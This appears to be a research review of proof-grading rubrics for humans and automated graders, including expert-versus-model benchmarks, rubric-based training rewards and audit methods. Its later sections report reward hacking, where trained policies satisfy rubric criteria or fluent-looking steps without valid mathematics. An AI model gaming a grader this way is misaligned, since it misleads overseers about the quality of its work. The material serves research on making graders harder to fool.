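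SUNY Geneseo's *ProofSpace* (2019) gives up to four points for mathematical content and four more for technique and writing. In principle, a proof that scores nothing for content could still earn half the points.

A holistic scale can also be strict. *Specs grading with the EMRF rubric, part 2* describes a student who made a serious algebra error early in a problem and then followed the rest of the procedure correctly. The teacher gave the work an R ("revision needed"), although the student argued for an M ("meets expectations"). Under a points scheme with follow-through, the student could have earned most of the marks.

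The International Mathematical Olympiad's 0-to-7 scale combines an overall judgement with partial credit. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had experts use this scale to grade 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Each problem had its own marking scheme, because partial credit was otherwise very subjective and inconsistent. Such a scheme might give 3 points for narrowing the solutions of an equation to two candidates, but a solution that stops there or ends with a false claim is still invalid. A developer training a grader to recognize valid solutions would have to set the pass mark close to 7.

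### A rubric that asks for reasoning

Henderson and colleagues suggest that instructors either consistently put the burden of proof on students or give much of the mark for the validity and quality of the written argument. In either case, students need to know the criteria, see model solutions and have enough time to write out their reasoning.

In *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric*, Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues (2016) tested a rubric of this kind on 15 new teaching assistants. The assistants first marked the two stone solutions without it. They then discussed the burden of proof in class and marked the solutions again with the rubric, which gave 2.5 of its 10 points for naming and justifying the physics principles.

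The rubric explicitly asked for reasoning. The brief solution named no principles and justified nothing, so the researchers gave it no points in that category. Yet 73% of the assistants gave it credit for naming useful principles, and 60% for justifying them.

| | Without the rubric | With the rubric | At the end of the semester, without it | Researchers' mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained solution, average | 7.93 | 7.98 | 8.16 | 6.50 |
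| Explained solution, standard deviation | 1.24 | 0.70 | 1.60 | |
| Brief solution, average | 7.07 | 6.07 | 7.65 | 4.00 |
| Brief solution, standard deviation | 2.71 | 1.68 | 3.10 | |

With the rubric, the assistants' average mark for the brief solution moved about a third of the way toward the researchers' mark. That gain had disappeared by the end of the semester, when the assistants again marked without the rubric.

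*The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (Marshman, Sayer and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account of the same trial. The assistants treated a second pair of solutions, to a roller coaster problem, in much the same way, so the result wasn't limited to one problem. In their written comments, 73% said the rubric would encourage good problem-solving habits, but 53% objected that it was too inflexible or made them take marks off right answers.

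Some assistants explained why they gave students the benefit of the doubt. One was sure that a student under time pressure had done part of the work in their head. Another had written brief solutions as a student and felt able to tell what the writer meant. Several had rarely lost marks for leaving out their own reasoning. These assistants judged the work partly by what they believed about its writer, as the mathematicians did when Davies and colleagues changed the supposed author of a proof.

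The rubric can also give high marks to wrong reasoning. The explained roller-coaster solution, like the explained stone solution, contained two cancelling mistakes. The researchers still gave it 8.25 out of 10, because it had a full diagram, a list of known quantities and well-explained principles. That may suit a course that wants to encourage explanation, but a policy trained on such marks could earn most of the points with a well-explained wrong solution.

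A rubric needs separate checks for whether the reasoning is present and whether it is valid. If markers deduct only a point or two for an invalid step, good explanations elsewhere can outweigh it.

### Better agreement or fewer false positives?

The rubric made the assistants agree more. For the explained solution, the standard deviation of their marks fell from 1.24 to 0.70, but their average hardly changed and stayed about 1.5 points above the researchers' mark. Anyone who looked only at agreement would have seen a clear improvement.

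The average squared distance from the researchers' mark separates the two effects:

average squared distance = (average mark − researchers' mark)² + variance of the marks.

For the explained solution, the error fell from 3.6 to 2.7, entirely because the variance shrank. For the brief solution, it fell from 16.8 to 7.1 because both the variance and the markers' shared generosity shrank. Averaging the marks of many assistants would reduce the effect of the variance but not the shared generosity. The researchers' mark isn't a perfect standard, since it reflects how they meant markers to use their own rubric.

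Studies of examiner training mostly measure agreement too. In *Thinking about making the right mark*, Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009) compared how often markers gave exactly the same mark as the Principal Examiner before and after training. In mathematics and physics, the training was a single meeting of five to six hours. The table covers the questions whose marking needed more than matching or simple scanning.

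| Markers | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, experienced | 88% | 87% |
| Mathematics, graduates new to marking | 79% | 87% |
| Physics, experienced | 76% | 79% |
| Physics, graduates new to marking | 67% | 77% |

The new markers improved most and nearly caught up with the experienced ones. In a separate study of 29 experienced biology examiners, agreement rose from 74% to between 77% and 80%, and no combination of meetings and feedback worked better than the others. None of these studies had an untrained control group, so practice may explain some of the gains.

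Training of this kind brings markers closer to the Principal Examiner, including in any mistakes that person makes. If the Principal Examiner credits missing reasoning, successful training will teach markers to do the same. These studies didn't count the invalid or unsupported steps that markers passed before and after training, so they don't show whether it reduces false positives.

Consistency can conflict with judging each solution on its merits. AQA's *Professional Development* guidance acknowledges that examiners sometimes see work that looks worthy of credit but can't reward it, because it doesn't fit the mark scheme and they have to mark 200,000 scripts consistently. A strict scheme causes a false negative in that case, and it can also cause false positives if every examiner awards a mark for an expected line without checking whether it follows.

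The most promising rules for reducing false positives require written evidence for each inference, reserve marks for conditions that solvers often forget, and stop a solution with an invalid step from passing overall. The evidence for these rules is indirect, and the rubric trial suggests that markers may not follow them unless they accept that the writer bears the burden of proof.

Stricter rules also reject some correct but brief solutions. That is a serious problem for an examination board, because a wrongly rejected answer can affect a pupil's grade. A developer can usually be stricter, since a policy can write out the missing step.

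## Do rubrics make automated graders harder to mislead?

Rubrics usually make automated graders less likely to pass a flawed proof, and a rubric written for the specific problem helps much more than general instructions. But no rubric design has caught every flawed proof in a large test, and most designs also make graders reject more valid proofs. The evidence comes mainly from critic models, because an ordinary PRM can't use a rubric.

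### A marking scheme for each problem

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma and colleagues measured how much a marking scheme helps, using ProofBench, their set of 435 model-written proofs that experts marked from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scheme for each problem from the official solutions. One scheme awards points for particular results, caps the total at 5 if a key lemma is flawed, and gives no points for merely stating theorems or working through specific cases. The experts treated the schemes as a guide and could give full credit to other valid approaches.

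Six models then marked the proofs with different materials. The table shows how far each model's average mark was above or below the experts' average.

| Grader | General instructions only | With a reference solution | With the marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
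| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

With only general instructions, all six graders were too generous. Part of this could be random error, since at least half of the proofs deserved a 0 or 1, which left little room to score them too low. Providing the marking scheme removed most of the excess for every grader, while providing the reference solution removed much less.

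Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six graders more generous again, and only o3 became more accurate. The reference solution shows how to complete the argument, so a grader may credit a proof with steps that appear only in the reference, much as the physics instructors filled in students' missing reasoning. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The scheme helped most with proofs that looked good but were wrong. o3's marks with and without the extra materials differed by at least 4 points on 20 proofs, 80% of which combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error. For example, o3 gave one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem 7 points without the materials. With them, it identified an inequality in the proof that fails for some values, and gave 1 point.

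Some of the improvement may come from the graders matching how the experts divided up the marks, rather than from finding errors, because both used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks differed more from the experts'.

Their final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both materials. Its marks differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, compared with 1.68 for a single o3 run with general instructions. In a best-of-16 test on 29 problems, the proofs ProofGrader chose had an average expert mark of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the best available proofs and 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that answered only "correct" or "incorrect". That grader can't rank the proofs it passes, so ProofGrader's lead over it reflects the finer scale as well as the scheme.

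### Flawed proofs that resemble the reference

A marking scheme can also mislead a weak grader. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by planting errors in reference solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes larger differences in marks more heavily. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 when given only the problem and the solution, and none reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

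Smaller models such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts when they had neither a rubric nor a reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution and invented content instead. On similar proofs written by a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, running without extended reasoning, marked 0.63 points too high without the rubric and reference solution and 3.23 points too high with them. These proofs were made to follow the reference closely except where the error is, which may have raised the scores from a grader that looks for resemblance.

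Stronger models given full information also erred in different directions. On average across the 48 solutions, Gemini 3 Pro marked 1.35 points too high, Kimi K2.5 marked 2.24 points too high, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.69 points too low.

Making the model argue for every possible mark helped some graders. In MABGrader, a method by Ospanov and colleagues, the model writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair the justifications are. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess from 1.38 points to 0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

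### How closely do frontier graders match experts?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of expert and model grading. Experts judged 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate-level and doctoral-level problems, and models then judged the same proofs without a reference solution or a problem-specific grading scheme. The table counts whole proofs.

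| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs passed | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that another model had judged inconsistently across repeated checks, so these rates are probably higher than on ordinary proofs. The results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. The graders differ greatly in strictness. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every valid proof and most flawed ones. GPT-5.5 rejects valid proofs and accepts flawed ones at similar rates. Of the 95 valid proofs it rejected, 94 had only trivial faults, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation.

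The last column shows that a correct rejection can be partly luck. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its explanation did not match the experts' in a quarter of those cases. Among the flawed proofs it passed, 88% contained a reasoning error or a structural error, such as a gap that leaves the argument incomplete. Kong and colleagues conclude that graders struggle to judge the argument as a whole.

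Graders err in both directions in other comparisons too, though leniency is more common. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, found that Llama 4 Maverick approved nearly three quarters of the flawed ones. In complex analysis, however, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked more harshly than the experts. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a manual review of 13 mistakes by an automated grader found the grader too lenient in 10. It had accepted proofs that left out an important step, usually when the general approach could have worked.

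Agreement between human and automated marks looks much better when researchers average over many proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems, after averaging the marks for each of 14 models. An average can be accurate even if many individual marks are too high or too low. The paper therefore recommends that people still check individual grades.

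### Rubric scores as a training reward

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a policy. They first examined how a small model trained only on final answers reached right answers by unsound reasoning, and sorted the faults into six types.

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
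| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the result for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Suddenly writes x = 1003 after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A Miracle Step is a jump to the right result without a valid derivation. To find out where these results come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for problems with the other faults. The model had probably memorized some of the answers, though the evidence is only a correlation.

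Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a rubric for each training problem. The rubrics require solvers to check conditions, justify general claims and connect each step to the next, but they are meant to accept any valid method. Given a problem, its rubric and a solution, a 4B model learned to write an analysis and give a score from 0 to 10. This grader reached an F1 of 0.69 at detecting right answers with unsound reasoning, compared with 0.55 for a 4B model that had only a general list of the six faults and 0.38 for a PRM. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric grader scored 10 out of 10 were unsound.

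Mang and colleagues trained one policy on these rubric scores and another on final answers. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the policy trained on rubric scores found at least one sound solution to 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the policy trained on final answers. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips.

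Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the grader's training data and judged which final solutions were sound, so the policy may have learned what Gemini accepts. A manual check found that Gemini did not favour the rubric-trained policy and that its judgements had an F1 of 0.90 against human ones. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, even a few mistakes can inflate the number of problems solved. If 100 attempts at a problem reach the right answer through unsound reasoning and the judge passes 1% of such solutions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The fall in Miracle Steps is therefore stronger evidence than the rise in problems solved.

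The experiment also doesn't show that the rubric format itself made the difference. Mang and colleagues didn't compare their grader with one trained on Gemini's scores without rubrics, because that would have required far more calls to Gemini.

### Checking the flaws that a grader reports

A grader can also give the right score for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a grader to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. If the expert's score was s and the grader's was s′, the reward was

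1 − |s′ − s|.

A grader could still invent a flaw in a bad proof and earn the full reward if its score was right. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. This may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the grader was trained to satisfy.

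The meta-verifier mainly protects valid proofs from invented objections. It can't directly catch a plausible error that the grader missed, because there is no reported flaw to examine. But it makes repeated checking more practical. Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs by generating many analyses of each one and having the meta-verifier test every reported flaw. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a score of 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

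They also rewarded the policy for assessing its own proofs accurately. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. A policy that wrote a worthless proof could earn up to 0.24 by rating it worthless and nothing by rating it perfect. On the hardest problems, the policy kept revising until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had gone through 16 rounds. Experts gave the resulting proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition and judged five of the six IMO 2025 problems fully solved. The final system worked well, but these results don't separate the meta-verifier's contribution from that of the extra computation.

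Kong and colleagues tested a similar idea in stages on 94 proofs, starting from a 35B model.

| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| With more expert-marked difficult proofs | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| With repaired proofs added as valid examples | 18.6% | 23.0% |
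| With eight checks that must all approve | 20.6% | 15.0% |

Rewarding the grader's reasons reduced the share of flawed proofs it passed by almost 5 percentage points without making it reject more valid ones. That is only about two proofs if half of the 94 were flawed. Adding valid examples had a larger effect on the balance between passing and rejecting proofs. The expert-marked proofs were mostly flawed, the opposite of the imbalance in PRM800K, and training on them had made the grader reject too many proofs.

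Evidence from outside mathematics also supports this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained graders of general answers to match both human verdicts and the reasons humans gave. These graders beat ones trained on verdicts alone by an average of 5% on two benchmarks.

### Letting one objection fail the proof

A single check often misses a subtle flaw, but repeating it helps only if the developer combines the results well. Suppose each check finds the flaw in a wrong proof 30% of the time and wrongly flags a valid proof 3% of the time. With nine independent checks, at least one finds the flaw 96% of the time, but 24% of valid proofs also get flagged at least once. A majority vote finds the flaw only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single check.

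*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule that a proof fails if any check finds an error. In the best version, the grader checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, the reported scores imply that GPT-5-mini passed 34% of the flawed proofs with a single check and 18% with this method. The share of valid proofs it rejected rose from 8% to 15%. In a preliminary test on 300 of these proofs, majority voting made almost no difference to the results.

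Some of the extra rejections were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected but the benchmark counts as valid. In 10, the model had found a critical error that the annotators missed; in 6, it had found a minor error; and in 4, there was no real error. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The rule is therefore useful only when the grader's objections are usually sound, or when something like a meta-verifier filters them.

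Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, applied the same rule to three open models on the same benchmark. Each model was given a reference solution and general marking instructions, and a proof counted as valid if its human mark was 6 or 7. The published rates are enough to calculate what share of valid and of invalid proofs passed.

| Rule | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs passed |
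|---|---|---|
| Two of three graders approve | 9% | 16% |
| All three approve | 22% | 7% |

For a policy that is right 30% of the time, switching from the first rule to the second would raise the upper limit on best-of-N accuracy from about 71% to 83%. But about one in seven of the proofs that all three graders passed were still flawed.

The graders would have caught more flawed proofs if they had not made so many of the same mistakes. Individually, the three graders passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the 659 flawed proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have passed only about 3 of these proofs, but all three passed about 45. Some of these may be borderline cases, such as a proof that the human marker gave 5, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that different models tend to miss the same errors.

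Grayzel also found that, on a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One cost about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude, so developers may be able to afford several checks when a reference solution is available. Grayzel doesn't extend this conclusion to proofs without a reference.

### Making the grader justify every step

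Developers can also reverse the default of approving any step that has no visible fault. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical computer science, the grader's prompt requires a positive justification for every step that the proof depends on. An uncertain step is "never given the benefit of the doubt for looking routine or standard". This puts the burden of proof on the writer, which only one of the six physics instructors did when grading the brief solution.

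Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, goes further and makes the grader write out each step in detail, listing what the proof has already established and which outside theorems the step uses. The grader can approve a step only after proving or citing each theorem and confirming that its conditions hold. To call a step flawed, the grader must point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, then check again whether the objection is serious. The proof passes only if every step passes.

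Sun compared this method with simpler ones on 21 research-level proofs, running each method three times.

| Method | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4 writes out every step | 10 | 8 |

Writing out every step caught the flawed proof whose formal style had misled all the simpler methods. But it rejected one more valid proof than reading sentence by sentence did, so both methods were right on 18 of the 21 proofs. Ten flawed proofs are too few to establish a low error rate. A grader that passes a quarter of flawed proofs would reject ten in a row about 6% of the time.

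The three valid proofs that Sun's grader rejected relied on unstated conventions. In one, the convention was that specialists assume a certain kind of group is linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. The grader did not make this assumption and rejected the proof, but accepted it when given the reference solution.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) found the same trade-off with a structured evaluation procedure for research-level mathematics. For proofs written in ordinary language, the procedure reduced false positives by a factor of up to 2.5, but false rejections rose and overall agreement with human evaluators did not improve. For proofs written as computer code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

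### Which rubric feature addresses which fault?

The table matches faults seen in PRMs with the rubric features that might prevent them. An empty cell means there is no direct test.

| Fault in PRMs | Rubric feature | Human counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for lucky answers | Judge the derivation and check the conditions it needs | No marks for a right answer that clearly comes from wrong working | Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 in training (Mang and colleagues) |
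| Unjustified jumps | Require a written reason for each step | Putting the burden of proof on the student | Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 in training (Mang and colleagues) |
| Ignoring the question | Give points only for results that this problem requires | Mark schemes written for each question | |
| Empty safe steps | Give no points without progress towards a listed result | No marks for a blank answer | |
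| Local checks that miss a global flaw | Check the whole proof as well as its parts | Mathematicians looking back and forth between lines | GPT-5-mini passed 18% of flawed proofs instead of 34%, counting all types of flaw (Huang and colleagues) |

Both empty cells concern faults that a points scheme should, in principle, handle well. For example, the policy that learned to write a single empty sentence would earn no points. But a points scheme can also award points for a required result even when the argument for it is invalid, so it needs deductions or caps for errors.

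The last row is only partial evidence because Huang and colleagues didn't separate global flaws from local ones. The improvement could have come mostly from closer reading of individual steps.

### Valid proofs by unexpected routes

A marking scheme is based on known solutions, so it can count against a new one. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of the solutions, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67%. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily, and it marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. It sometimes gave lower marks to solutions that took a different approach from the instructor's.

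Strong graders handle alternative routes better when they can depart from the grading scheme. Ma and colleagues told graders either to follow the scheme literally or to accept equivalent steps. o3 was more accurate with the flexible instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were more accurate with the literal ones because they were otherwise too generous. A developer who uses a weaker grader may therefore have to choose between passing more flawed proofs and penalizing unusual valid ones.

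Penalizing unusual methods during training could make a policy less likely to use them. Mang and colleagues point out that their grader stays fixed while the policy improves, so the grader may come to score new but valid reasoning too low.

### Errors and gaps in the rubric

Language models can write grading schemes quickly, but not always well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the official solutions when it wrote the ProofBench schemes, yet experts judged only about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. If a scheme leaves out a necessary condition, a grader that follows it will miss that omission in every solution, and repeating the check with the same scheme wouldn't help.

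Open research problems may have no reference solution, and Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good grading scheme without one as an unsolved problem. One way around this is to choose tasks that don't require the grader to check a proof. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Any proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model offered one. This tests whether a model produces convincing false proofs, but it can't identify which of the model's other proofs are valid.

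### Solutions shaped to the rubric

A policy in training can learn to satisfy the rubric without doing good mathematics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this problem to the usual way of adding up points. If s_i is 1 when a solution meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i,

leaving aside penalties. With ten equally weighted criteria, a solution that fails the only critical one can still score 0.9. A policy may find it easier to perfect the other nine than to fix the critical step. The paper considers grouping criteria that must all hold. If the critical criterion belongs to a group worth half the marks, failing it costs the whole group and the solution scores at most 0.5.

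A cap on the score works similarly but can be too lenient. The ProofBench scheme caps a proof with a flawed lemma at 5 out of 7, so an invalid proof can still earn 71% of the available reward.

A better grader doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistakes in applying the criteria from gaps in the criteria themselves. Stronger graders made fewer mistakes in applying the criteria. But they ranked a trained policy's answers above the original model's when using the rubric, and below them when judging overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. A rubric that rewards a stated strategy, explicit conditions and a clear conclusion could have the same effect on mathematical proofs, though the answers in this study were not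 proofs.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent this by leaving out randomly chosen criteria during training, which gives the policy less of a fixed target. It also tracks how far the policy has learned to exploit its grader. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another family grades the policy's answers to a separate set of questions, and the researchers count the criteria that the training grader marks as met but the stronger model marks as unmet. If the share of such criteria rises along with the reward, some of the apparent progress comes from the training grader's mistakes.

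## How can one tell that a grader is rewarding fluency?

A grader that rewards fluency will score a wrong step higher when it reads well. To test for this, a developer can write a valid and an invalid version of the same step, word each one both fluently and haltingly, and compare the grader's scores for all four.

### The two-by-two test

Take the equation √(x + 2) = x again. The grader sees the problem and the first three lines of the solution, which end at (x − 2)(x + 1) = 0. One of these lines comes next:

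| | Fluent | Halting |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | "Hence the only possible solutions are x = 2 and x = −1." | "so then, um, 2 and −1, those are, the only possible solutions, those" |
| **Invalid** | "Hence the only solutions are x = 2 and x = −1." | "so then, um, 2 and −1, those are, the only solutions, those" |

The valid and invalid versions differ only in the word "possible", which matters because the factoring doesn't show that both numbers work. The difference needs to be this small. If the valid version also substituted both numbers into the equation, a grader that gives credit for anything resembling a check would score that version higher and seem to have found the error.

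The claims in the halting versions are as firm as those in the fluent ones, because adding "I think" would mix the effect of confidence with the effect of fluency. It would also weaken the claim, which could justify a different score.

Two differences between the scores measure what the grader responds to:

validity gap V = score(valid, fluent) − score(invalid, fluent)

fluency gap F = score(invalid, fluent) − score(invalid, halting)

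A good grader has a large V and an F close to zero. The table shows four possible patterns, with invented scores.

| Grader | Valid, fluent | Valid, halting | Invalid, fluent | Invalid, halting | V | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

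Grader A detects the error, but Grader B rewards fluency. In best-of-N selection, Grader B would choose the fluent but wrong line (scored 0.90) over the halting but correct one (0.50).

Grader C misses the error however the line is worded. It may be responding to plausibility, or it may approve almost everything. Testing it on a fifth version, "Hence the only solutions are x = 2 and x = 7", can distinguish these explanations, because a grader that responds to plausibility should reject that line.

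Grader D's scores partly reflect the error, but fluent wording lifts the wrong line above a cutoff of 0.5. Fluent wording adds about 1.5 to the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), of both right and wrong lines. The raw gain is larger for wrong lines (0.35 versus 0.15) because scores can't exceed 1 and differences shrink near the top.

A single step is weak evidence, so the test needs a few hundred steps from different problems, including some with the missing conditions and circular arguments that graders often pass. Two mathematicians should confirm, without seeing the scores, that the fluent and halting versions of each step make the same claim. A separate language model can be used to check that the halting versions have higher surprisal.

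Comparing two versions of the same step takes fewer examples than comparing unrelated steps. Suppose a grader passes only the fluent version in 15% of pairs, passes only the halting version in 5%, and gives both the same verdict in the rest. The pass rates then differ by 10 points, and measuring this difference to within 5 points takes about 290 pairs. If the fluent and halting steps were unrelated and passed at rates of 70% and 60%, the developer would need about 690 of each.

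Tiwari and colleagues list four criteria for a robust PRM. Its score should stay the same when only the style changes, should fall when the logic breaks, should not rise in response to text designed to inflate it, and should make a policy more accurate when used for training. F tests the first criterion and V tests the second. Testing the other two requires attacking the grader and training a policy on its scores.

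### Three cheap controls

One test is to swap the question and keep the solution word for word, so that fluency can't explain any difference in score. The most useful swap turns a wrong step into a right one. Suppose a solution to √(x + 2) = x leaves out the squaring and begins "This leads to x² − x − 2 = 0." The same text could then answer either √(x + 2) = x or x + 2 = x². The step "Hence the only solutions are x = 2 and x = −1" is false for the first equation and true for the second. A grader that gives the step the same score in both cases isn't making proper use of the question.

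One control is to remove the question and grade the steps again. The developer should first separate the steps that depend on the question, such as the claim about the solutions, from those that don't, such as the factoring. The score for the factoring should stay about the same without the question. If the grader still confidently approves the claim, it is relying on something other than the question.

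Scoring several fluent paraphrases of each step shows how much the score varies when only the wording changes. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions, the changes in Qwen-PRM-7B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.03. An F of 0.02 on one step could therefore be noise, but an average F of 0.02 over 300 steps probably isn't.

### Planting errors, as examination boards do

AQA's *Inside assessment* (2019) describes how examination boards test their examiners while they work. Senior examiners mark a selection of pupils' answers in advance, and the on-screen marking system mixes these "seeds" at random into other examiners' work without identifying them. If an examiner's marks are too far from the senior marks on a set number of seeds, the board stops that examiner from marking. AQA's examiners marked about 12 million seeds in 2018.

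Asking examiners how well they are marking isn't a dependable way to judge their accuracy. Suto and Nadas found that mathematics markers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and *An exploration of self-confidence and insight into marking accuracy* reports very different patterns for mathematics and physics markers.

A developer can run a similar audit on an automated grader:

1. Collect solutions that the policy wrote in normal use, and have experts confirm that every step is right.
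2. In half of the solutions, replace one step with a wrong one. In the other half, replace one step with a valid rewording, so that signs of editing don't give the errors away.
3. Mix these solutions into the grader's ordinary work, with the usual prompt and format. The prompt shouldn't hint at an error, because judges who are asked to find one often flag sound solutions, as Mittal and Arike found.
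4. Record the verdict on the replaced step. The share of wrong replacements that pass is the step-level FPR. The share of valid rewordings that fail shows whether the grader is simply strict.
5. If the grader stops before it reaches the replaced step, count that case separately.
6. Keep the seeds out of all training data, since a grader trained on them could learn to recognize them.

AQA allows examiners to differ from the senior mark by one mark on questions worth four to seven marks, but allows no difference on questions worth one to three. A verdict on a single step is like a one-mark question, so it should have no tolerance either. An exam board treats marks that are too high and too low alike, but a developer has to count them separately to calculate a false positive rate (FPR).

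### How many errors to plant

To estimate an FPR of about p to within w on either side, with 95% confidence, the number of wrong steps needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w².

| Aim | Wrong steps needed |
|---|---|
| Measure an FPR near 70% to within 5 points | about 330 |
| Measure an FPR near 50% to within 5 points | about 390 |
| Measure an FPR near 20% to within 5 points | about 250 |
| Show that the FPR is below about 5% | 60, with no misses |
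| Show that the FPR is below 1% | about 300, with no misses |

The last two rows use a different calculation. If the true FPR were 5%, a grader would catch 60 errors in a row only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A single miss among the 60 raises the upper bound to nearly 8%.

These numbers apply when the errors are independent. Ten wrong steps from one solution, or ten copies of the same mistake with different values, provide much less information than ten unrelated errors. The simplest fix is to plant one error in each solution and vary the type of error.

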